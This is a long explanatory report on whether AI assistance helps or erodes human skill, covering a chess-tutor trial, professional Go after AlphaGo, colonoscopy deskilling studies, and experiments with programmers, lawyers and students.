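In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that over the 12 weeks, performance without AI help improved by 30% among students with the button and by 64% among students without it. The gap remained when the researchers retested the students some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

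INSEAD Knowledge does not name the scale behind the percentages, which makes them hard to interpret. Three more correct answers would be a 60% improvement for a student who started with 5, but only 30% for one who started with 10. The figures can't be gains in Elo rating, since a 64% gain would take a club player from 1,200 to almost 2,000 in three months.

The researchers assigned students at random, so both groups should have started at about the same level. The group with the button gained less than half as much as the group without it. Since both groups improved, the trial shows slower learning, not a loss of existing skill.

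#### More requests every week

Students who could press a button to see the best move used it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by week 12, or once every three or four moves. At first they did better in training games than students without the button, but the students without it kept improving and eventually caught up, even though the others could still use it.

The students knew that they were relying on the button too much. One said that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many said that pressing it made them feel less accomplished and made training less rewarding. When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of this group chose training with no tips, making it the most popular answer.

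The platform may have made the button more tempting than it would be elsewhere, because it ranked students on a leaderboard partly by performance. A student who cares about their rank has a reason to ask for the best move even if it teaches them less.

#### Who lost most, and why

The button harmed less motivated students most. Poulidis and his co-authors measured motivation by how many hours a week students had spent on chess before the trial. Those who had spent more hours lost much less learning to the button, though they still lost some. Greater skill did not reduce the loss in the same way, and advanced players over-relied on the button as beginners did.

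Students learned less when they asked for the move in positions that were difficult but within their ability. Asking in trivial positions, or in ones far beyond them, made little difference. This fits the idea that people learn by struggling with problems they can just about solve. But students chose when to press the button, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the button reduced learning.

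Students with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this alone would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%, explaining roughly 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The rest would come from what students did during each game. Learning is unlikely to be exactly proportional, but missed practice seems to have been a substantial part of the harm.

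Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before they see a hint, or limiting how many hints they can request. Both remedies are plausible, but the trial tested neither.

#### Was AI worse than no AI?

The trial compared two designs of an AI tutor and found that adding a button for the answer made the tutor much less effective. It had no randomly chosen group without AI, so it can't show whether either design was better than learning without AI. It also can't show whether the alerts helped, since everyone received them.

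The researchers also looked at students outside the trial who never used the platform. Glessmer reports that both groups in the trial improved more than those students. This suggests that AI help was not worse than none, but it is not conclusive, because the students in the trial had agreed to take part and were paid to practise. They might have improved more with any extra training.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a short logic-puzzle experiment that included a group without AI. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

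### What a novice can learn from a move without a reason

The button in the chess trial showed a move and an explanation of it. An engine on its own gives only a move, an evaluation and a likely continuation. A grandmaster can often work out the reason for the move from these, but a novice may learn only what to play in one position that will probably never come up again.

An engine's best move can be bad advice for a novice. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the engine picks the move assuming the best follow-up moves, which a person may not find. Suppose a sacrifice gives a 90% chance of winning if the player continues correctly and 20% otherwise, and a novice finds the right continuation 30% of the time. The novice's chance of winning is then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%, or 41%. A quiet move that gives a 60% chance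 however the player continues would be better for the novice.

Narayanan and colleagues propose basing advice on how people really play. In this example, their adviser would recommend the quiet move. That should help novices win more games, but it might not teach them more, since the sacrifice may contain an idea worth learning.

#### Do reasons help?

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people learn more when a recommended move comes with a reason. They recruited people online who knew the rules of chess and gave them up to ten practice puzzles, then five test puzzles without help. The puzzles used two basic tactics: forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

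When participants made a mistake in practice, everyone saw the best move. One group got nothing else. Another got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The last group got a real one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers scored each puzzle as

score = 1/√(moves × seconds)

A player who solved a puzzle in the minimum of two moves would score 0.129 if they took 30 seconds and 0.102 if they took 48 seconds.

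| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Real | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who had received real reasons did significantly better in the test than people who had received meaningless ones. They also did better than people who had seen only the move, but that difference could be due to chance.

The evidence is also thin. Shymanski and colleagues removed unfinished attempts and those that took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left 208 of 371 test attempts, from 70 people. The scores therefore measure how quickly people solved the puzzles they managed to solve, and give little information about how many they failed.

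The participants could not tell which explanations were useful. Participants who got real reasons did not rate their explanations as more informative than participants who got empty ones did, and satisfaction was about the same in all three groups. A developer who relied on user ratings could therefore end up with an engine that gives useless reasons. Students in the chess-club trial recognized that too much help was bad for them, but novices seem to find it harder to recognize a bad explanation.

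The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, so the experiment shows what good reasons can do, not whether an engine can supply them.

#### Engines that play like people

Some developers instead build engines that predict what a person would play. An ordinary engine can be weakened by cutting its search short or adding random errors, but its mistakes may look nothing like a beginner's. *Matilda* (2026) describes the development of Maia, a family of programs that learn from human games. The first version, from 2020, used a separate neural network for each rating band. Maia-2, from 2024, used one network for all levels, and Maia-3 is now the most accurate predictor of human moves. A related program can imitate an individual player after seeing about 20 of their games, whereas an earlier method needed at least 5,000.

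These programs could make the human mistakes that the old chess computers did not. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting but finds the engine's best move at higher ones. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A student who practised against the low setting would regularly get chances to punish the kinds of errors weak players make.

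The same positions could help a tutor choose exercises. If Maia-2 doesn't predict a move when set to a student's level but does when set slightly higher, the move is probably difficult for that student but not out of reach. In the chess-club trial, asking for the answer did the most damage in positions like these.

*Chessformer* (2026), which introduces Maia-3, lists teaching and tutoring among its possible uses. But the paper's standard test measures how often the program predicts the move a person played, and a program that does this well isn't necessarily a good teacher. Maia-3 also learned from blitz games, so it may reproduce the mistakes people make in a hurry better than those they make in slow games. Researchers could test whether it helps students by having some practise against Maia-3 and others against a conventional engine, then comparing how well each group punishes human opponents'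 blunders.

Human-like engines don't explain their moves either. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia predicts moves without explicitly modelling the thinking behind them. Maia can show a player rated 1,200 which move a player rated 1,600 would probably choose, but a coach or a book still has to explain what the stronger player noticed.

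## What happened in Go after AlphaGo

Within a few years of the first superhuman programs, professional Go players made clearly better opening moves in tournaments that forbid consulting a program. They also left known sequences earlier. Whether their openings became more alike depends on how far into the game one looks.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board wins. Most professionals play in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

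Go gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison than chess because superhuman play arrived suddenly. Chess engines took decades to go from weak to unbeatable, and players learned from them all along. Go programs before 2016 had ratings below 2,000, on a scale where the best humans reached about 3,800. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match that Lee had expected to sweep. In February 2017 an update to the program Leela gave the public a player stronger than any professional. Neither program was a response to changes in professional play. DeepMind chose Go for its complexity, and Leela's developer had no interest in playing it. The quality of professionals' moves had also stayed much the same since 1950, so no strong upward trend could be confused with the effect of AI. However, all professionals could get the programs at almost the same time,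 which makes it hard to find a comparison group.

### Better moves after decades of little change

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. Their grader was KataGo, a superhuman program. In each position KataGo picked its own best move, and then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the professional had played. The score for a decision is

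score = 100 − (W_AI − W_human)

where both chances are percentages. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the decision scores 97. KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns for each decision, or 58 billion in total. Shin and colleagues graded only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work suggested that players learn from AI mainly in that phase.

Scores stayed nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. After adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, Shin and colleagues found that ordinary moves scored about 0.6 percentage points higher after superhuman programs arrived. The gain per move is small, but it adds up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

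The researchers also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50, and one where it comes at move 15 scores 45. This index tends to fall over time because a growing database contains more of the possible sequences, but it jumped after 2016 and 2017.

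The novel moves improved too. In the regression, they scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves at the same stage of the game before superhuman programs, and only about 0.09 points lower afterwards. They therefore improved more than other moves and nearly caught up. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* goes further, reporting that novel moves came to contribute more to good decisions than known moves did.

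The extra improvement on novel moves explains little of the overall gain. By this definition each game has one novel move, so even an extra half-point on that move raises the average over 60 moves by less than 0.01 points. Novelty could still have helped indirectly, for example if new moves led to positions that players understood better than their opponents did. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

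### Who gained most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied professional games from 2015 to 2019, the years around Leela's release. They used a related program, Leela Zero, to grade the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games, or 749,190 moves in total. Before the release, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards, that gap was 0.756 points smaller on average, a drop of about 30%.

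The improvement was gradual, as one would expect if people were learning. Move quality had been rising by 0.007 points a quarter before the release and rose by about 0.12 a quarter after it. Moves that cut a player's winning chances by 10 points or more became about a third less common, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by about a fifth.

Choi and colleagues had no record of who trained with a program, so they compared groups that probably used the programs to different degrees. Players younger than about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and the two groups had followed parallel trends before. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where the public showed far less interest in AlphaGo. Older and Japanese players surely used the programs to some extent too, so these comparisons understate the effect.

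Strong and weak professionals both improved. The bottom fifth closed up to 49% of their gap to the program and the top tenth up to 45%, so the difference in skill between them narrowed slightly. Professionals seem to have needed a program that was better than they were. Choi and colleagues found no visible improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than professionals. Similarly, the home chess computers of the 1980s had helped only players who were weaker than the machine.

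The grader behind all these scores resembles the programs the players trained with, so it might score moves higher for being familiar. Game results don't have this problem. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Some of this increase could have happened without AI, because young players tend to get stronger and older ones weaker over several years. After Choi and colleagues adjusted for the players involved and their annual rankings, the gain was 2.4 percentage points, and they attributed only about 19% of it to better opening moves. The game results agree with the scores but add only modest support.

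South Korean professionals doing military service are closer to a control group. An earlier study by Shin and others compared these players, who had no access to the new programs, with colleagues who could use them. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the soldiers did not play significantly better than before, while their peers did. This makes it less likely that a biased grader or some general change in professional Go produced the whole improvement. But the lack of programs may not be all that held the soldiers back, because people in the army also have less time to practise and fewer strong opponents. A small group can also improve somewhat without the change being statistically significant.

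### More novelty, less variety

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues argue in their September 2026 review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, that much of the disagreement about whether AI enriches or impoverishes culture comes from treating novelty and diversity as one thing. Novelty is how far a single item departs from what came before, while diversity is how much the items in a set differ from each other.

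Suppose 100 players play 50 games, ten in each of five known openings, and every game first departs from previously recorded games at move 12. The players then all study the same program, and in the next round all 50 games have the same new move at move 6. On Shin and colleagues' index, novelty rises from 48 to 54, while the number of openings in use falls from five to one.

In the third round everyone plays that move again. It no longer counts as novel, but the players are still all using the same opening. A burst of novelty can therefore fade and leave a lasting loss of variety.

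Novelty can also stay high for some time while variety stays low. When a move has only just become popular, few recorded games include it, so players who choose it soon reach positions not found in earlier games. The rise in novelty after 2017 is therefore compatible with openings becoming either more or less varied, and finding out which happened requires measuring variety directly.

### Four centuries of openings

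*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. It looks mainly at Black's first move and White's reply, which shape much of what follows. Players have used 256 pairs of these moves, but the eight most common account for 90% of games.

Beheim turned the entropy of these pairs into an effective number of openings. A value of five means play was as varied as if players had used five openings equally often. Recent years contain far more games, which could make them look more varied, so Beheim repeatedly drew random samples of 100 games from each period and averaged the results.

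Variety has risen and fallen several times. In the early 1930s young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen experimented with radically new openings, most of which disappeared after the Second World War. Variety recovered in the 1970s and peaked in the early 1980s, at a level that only one period before 1945 had exceeded. It then declined, with low points in 1996 and 2012.

On this measure, most of the narrowing came before superhuman programs arrived, and their arrival coincided with a moderate increase in variety. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Moves three to five followed a similar pattern. Beheim concludes that AI caused only a modest and brief disruption.

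Beheim links that narrowing to changes in who played whom. Professionals once played in many small groups and later in a few very large ones. In a large, well-connected group, a good idea reaches everyone quickly, and players can abandon alternatives before anyone has explored them properly. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and international tournaments, game databases and online play all expanded during the same decades.

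Go players could converge on one opinion without a program. By the early 1990s, a certain eighth move in one opening had become increasingly popular and had a respectable record. Go Seigen, one of the most respected players of the century, criticized it in 1996, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Youngblood and colleagues use Beheim's history to argue that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate the effect of the program from the effect of the networks that spread its ideas.

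The first two moves may also show little of AI's influence. Programs that taught themselves Go without any human games settled on much the same families of openings as people had, so players had little reason to change their first moves. There are signs that play became less varied further into the opening. Beheim also mapped the common continuations up to move seven. In one popular family, where Black and White begin in neighbouring corners on the points four lines from each edge, the number of these continuations grew greatly in the internet era and shrank after superhuman programs arrived.

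That contraction fits the conclusion of *The dual edges of AI: Advancing knowledge while reducing diversity* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021. According to *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* (MIT FutureTech, 2023), a summary of the same team's related work, they analysed every move in 69,974 games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 study as evidence that exposure to AI led players to converge on fewer patterns.

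Beheim's findings and those of Choi's team can both be right. Players may spread their games over slightly more starting positions, while everyone who reaches a given position continues as the programs recommend. Variety would then rise in the first two moves and fall afterward. As in chess, counting only the first two moves would miss the narrowing.

### Did players copy the programs or understand them?

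Professionals may have memorized the programs' moves or learned to judge positions better. As in chess, the best evidence of which happened comes from moves beyond their preparation.

#### Signs of copying

After Leela's release, professionals more often chose the move the program ranked first. Choi and colleagues found that the share of such moves rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. The difference was 2.5 points for moves in the program's top three and 1.8 points for moves in its top five. So about 1.3 of the 3.1 points came from players replacing a move ranked second to fifth with the one ranked first. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would better judgement if the top move was often noticeably stronger than the next few.

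The raw rate at which human moves match a program's is hard to interpret in Go, as in chess. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of 300 years of games, in which human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. The increase became steep after 2017, which suggests copying. But for most of that period there was no program to copy, and the match rate rose because people got better at Go.

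Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, is nicknamed "Shintelligence" because his moves resemble AI's. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) reports that 37.5% of his moves matched AI's in a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League. In a separate study, Shin and colleagues graded professional moves, most of them played by people who had never seen a superhuman program, and found that about 40% matched KataGo's choice. A match rate therefore means little without a baseline. These two rates don't show that Shin Jin-seo agrees with AI less than his predecessors did, because they come from different programs and perhaps different stages of the game.

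Shin Jin-seo's account of his training suggests that he tries to do more than memorize. He rearranges the stones on the screen to work out the reasons for a suggestion, and says, "I constantly think about why AI chose a move." In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, he also said that the old habit of replaying games with other players to find the mistakes had become "almost meaningless". Players used to hear several opinions in those sessions, but now they can all get much the same opinion from AI.

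#### Tests of memorization

Shin and colleagues tested the memorization explanation in several ways. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining 60% had still improved. Moves played just after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorized sequence would no longer apply, had also improved.

They then divided the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence, so players could hardly have memorized the best move for the whole board. The quality of play still rose in every block up to move 50.

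These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which players recite one long sequence from the first move. They are less convincing against other kinds. Go players memorize standard sequences for a single corner, called joseki, and can use them even when the rest of the board is new. Beheim cites two games, from 1916 and 2017, that share five consecutive moves at different points in the opening. A player could also have memorized another program's move that is KataGo's second choice, which would count as different from KataGo's move but still score well. Good preparation also includes replies to an opponent's likely departures from a memorized sequence, which Shin Jin-seo says he studies.

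The researchers also tested whether players had copied their new moves from programs. They added 600,000 moves from games that a superhuman program had played against itself and treated them as if they had come before 2016, so that a human move repeating one of these sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed, and it persisted among novel moves that KataGo would not have chosen. This is good evidence that players found some new ideas of their own, although 600,000 moves cover only a tiny part of what players might have seen in private study.

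#### Play after the opening

If players had mostly gained general understanding, their later moves should have improved too. Choi and colleagues found that the effect shrank as they included more of the game. Over the first 30 moves, younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older ones. Over the first 180 moves, the average was only 0.050. If we assume that all the games lasted that long, this implies an average for moves 31 to 180 of

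(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02

The younger players' extra gain after move 30 was therefore about a tenth of what it was in the opening. Preparation would produce this sharp drop, but Choi and colleagues suggest that players had more to learn in the opening, where they have the most options and the consequences are hardest to calculate. The drop may also partly reflect the measure, because scores based on winning chances become less sensitive once one player is far ahead. The calculation doesn't measure improvements that young and old players shared.

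Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change in the character of play throughout the game. They measured "strategic tension", or how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. Their method treats groups of connected stones, and areas that neither side controls yet, as points in a network. They add a stone at a random empty place, use KataGo to estimate how that changes who will end up owning each part of the board, and repeat this several times. They link parts whose expected ownership tends to change together, and give more weight to links between nearby parts.

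Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of link strengths, and it is high when many parts are strongly connected. Suppose a board has four groups and every link has a strength of 1. If the groups form two separate pairs, tension is 1, and a player can deal with each pair separately. If all four groups are linked to each other, tension is 3, and a move against one group affects the other three.

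Cerioli and colleagues calculated tension over the first 200 moves of top professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly steady until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Since 2016, professionals have left more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did, and the tension in their games is close to that in Leela Zero's.

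The change seems to lie in how the stones work together. Memorizing openings alone can't explain it, because tension is highest in the middle of the game. Players also didn't simply copy where programs tend to put their stones. Compared with earlier professionals, they play slightly closer to the previous move and farther from the edge, which is the opposite of what the engines in computer tournaments do.

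The timing only partly fits an effect of AI, because the rise began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point to early versions of Crazy Stone, but Choi and colleagues found that even the much later 2015 version did not improve professionals' opening moves. The growth of online play is at least as plausible a cause of the early rise. The peak just after AlphaGo is harder to explain without AI.

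Among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, because beginners get into tangled local fights all over the board. Cerioli and colleagues take this as evidence that the rise among professionals reflects a new style rather than a general gain in skill. To see how well professionals handle the more complicated positions, they counted errors that lost at least three points of territory while the game was still close. Professionals since 2016 made almost none in the first 40 moves. They made such errors on 5–10% of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on nearly 15% towards move 190, while the engines' rate stayed low throughout.

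Thorough opening preparation would explain why players open near-perfectly and then make steadily more errors once they must think for themselves. But errors could also increase because players get tired, run short of time and face more complicated positions as a game goes on. Cerioli and colleagues counted these errors only in games since 2016. Counting them the same way in earlier professional games would show whether the middle game has improved along with the opening.

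## Does AI help weaken skill in other work?

AI help weakens skill in some kinds of work and study, mainly when the AI does the exercise the learner would have learned from. School pupils and programmers who could get complete answers from an assistant did worse once they had to work alone. But university students who used AI to prepare for a paid test did better than students who studied without it. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker and comes mostly from one study of Polish doctors.

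### The argument from chess

People who cite chess as a reason for optimism usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Chess players have kept or raised their unaided skill while training with machines far better than they are.
2. Whatever protected their skill also exists in other kinds of work.
3. So AI advice need not make people in those kinds of work less skilled.

The first premise is fairly well supported for elite players, whose moves have improved slightly since the 1980s, though engines may explain only part of the improvement. But it shows only that people can stay skilled even when a machine is better. Predicting what will happen to a doctor or a programmer also requires the second premise, and chess has at least four features that many jobs lack.

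Chess players have to compete without an engine, and No More Marking's *Three things chess can teach us about education* argues that this rule shapes all their training. A player can study a library of endgames but has to memorize them, because the library won't be available during the game. Students who sit supervised exams and lawyers who have to answer a judge's questions on the spot are in the same position. Most office workers will still have the AI assistant they trained with when they do the job, so they have little immediate reason to keep the skill up. We should expect them to delegate more over time, and any loss of skill should stay hidden until the tool fails.

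Chess players also find out quickly how good they are. When they play badly, they lose, their rating drops, and an engine can identify the losing move. Call-centre workers get similarly fast feedback, because they soon see whether the customer's problem is solved. But a doctor who overlooks a growth in a patient's bowel may not find out for years, if ever. Where feedback is this slow, skill could decline without anyone noticing.

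In the chess-club experiment, the answer button did the most harm to the least motivated students. Most people who play chess want to be good at it, and so do most musicians and competitive programmers in their own fields. A pupil in a compulsory maths class, or someone paid a flat fee for an online task, may mainly want to finish. If motivation protects skill, these people are likely to take the answer and learn less.

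Engines are also nearly always right about which move is best, so a student who trusts one rarely learns something false. AI advisers come closest to this reliability where software can check the answer, as in arithmetic or well-tested code, and are further from it in law and much of medicine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites an experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. An unreliable adviser will probably teach people some of its mistakes. It also makes losing skill more harmful, because somebody has to catch its errors. But people have less reason to think for themselves when an adviser is usually right.

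### Experienced workers

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", or failing to acquire it. To show a loss, researchers have to compare people's unaided work before and after they start using AI, while for never-skilling they have to compare learners who had help with learners who didn't.

#### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of a loss of skill comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without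 it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

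The argument from chess would predict this for a job with such slow feedback, but other changes could also explain it. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in total in the second period, up from 795. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the other measures did not clearly decline. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

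The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the same three months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they had worked without it before. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else, such as a change in patients, had lowered detection both with and without the software. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

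Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a lapse of attention would be just as dangerous for the patient as a loss of skill, but probably easier to reverse.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens after doctors stop using the software altogether. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

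| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Once adjusted for differences between patients, the results rule out a fall as large as the Polish estimate in either group, though the two studies counted different growths. But the less experienced doctors' third phase came about 17 months after their first, on average. We would normally expect them to improve in that time, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

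Pedersen and colleagues think the studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on their attention had no time to fade. They describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection rates without AI held steady after the software was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

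#### Call centres and patent law

Two studies of other jobs suggest that workers can learn from an AI assistant they use every day. Yao cites a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and others in which the assistant sometimes went down. During these outages, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

The other study is a randomized trial with practising patent lawyers, which David Autor registered in 2025. According to the newsletter The Signal, it covered 133 lawyers at 11 US firms over three months. Some had access to a specialized AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims. In a final task without AI, these lawyers scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had never had the tool, enough to move an average lawyer to about the 63rd percentile.

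The senior lawyers accounted for that advantage, with a lead of 0.45 standard deviations. Yao reports that junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If they are right, a profession can do well on average while some of its newest members fail to learn the job.

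### Learners who could ask for the answer

#### Programmers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how 52 programmers learned Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way the effect is large, about 0.74 standard deviations, though an experiment with 52 people is too small to measure it precisely. The biggest difference was in debugging, or diagnosing errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had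 to fix them alone. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. Seven programmers asked it only about concepts and averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as people without AI. Four had it write all the code, finished fastest and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their work, and they were the slowest and scored lowest, averaging 24%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, those who asked for more help may have been weaker to begin with.

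AI help can remove useful feedback even from a job that used to have plenty of it. Programming, like chess, gives quick feedback, because code either works or fails. But when an assistant has written the code, a successful run no longer shows what the programmer understands, whereas a tournament result still measures the chess player alone.

#### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared two kinds of AI tutor in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, which would solve a problem if asked. A second group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and a third had no AI.

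Students with the ordinary version got 48% higher grades in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower grades in an exam everyone took without AI. A student who would otherwise have scored 60 would get about 50. The hint-giving tutor removed most of this loss, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) points out that tutors that hold back answers have not yet been shown to beat studying without AI.

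Two of the researchers also ran the chess-club experiment, which had much the same result. So even in chess, banning engines from tournaments doesn't fully protect the skills of players who rely on an engine instead of thinking for themselves in training.

#### Giving up sooner

The damage can appear within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions. Participants could skip any question.

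| | People analysed | Solved: AI removed | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: AI removed | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7%† |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

† The difference in skipping could be due to chance.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but someone with AI could solve three without understanding fractions. The second experiment used a pretest without AI instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6.

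In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. As in the programming experiment, people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The people with AI had practised less, and some may have stopped trying. They earned the same fee however many questions they solved, so they had little reason to work at a problem that an assistant had just been solving for them. This supports the idea that motivation matters, but it makes the result a poor guide to people whose job or exam grade depends on the answer. *When AI performs, what remains?* raises a similar caution about any test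 given immediately after the AI is removed, because people may still be adjusting to the change.

Mistakes by the AI can't explain these losses, so accuracy alone evidently doesn't prevent them. Liu and colleagues gave the assistant the correct solution to every problem in advance, and the programmers' assistant could produce correct code for both tasks.

### Students who learned more with AI

Two trials with university students found the opposite. Both appeared as discussion papers from IZA, a network of labour economists. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook, then took a test without the book or AI. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the book.

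The tutor seems to have worked less well when students first had to read alone for ten minutes, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Students who could use it from the start gained 0.34 standard deviations, while those who had to wait gained 0.13, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor opened, whereas the others started slowly and asked more over time. A forced delay is therefore not an obvious remedy, although it might work better for exercises than for reading.

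In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and let some of them use ordinary AI tools. On a knowledge test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

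Conversation records show that the AI users mainly used ChatGPT in two ways. About half mostly asked for explanations, and they still had their gains in knowledge a week later. About a third had it do the work for them. They wrote better essays while AI was available, but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

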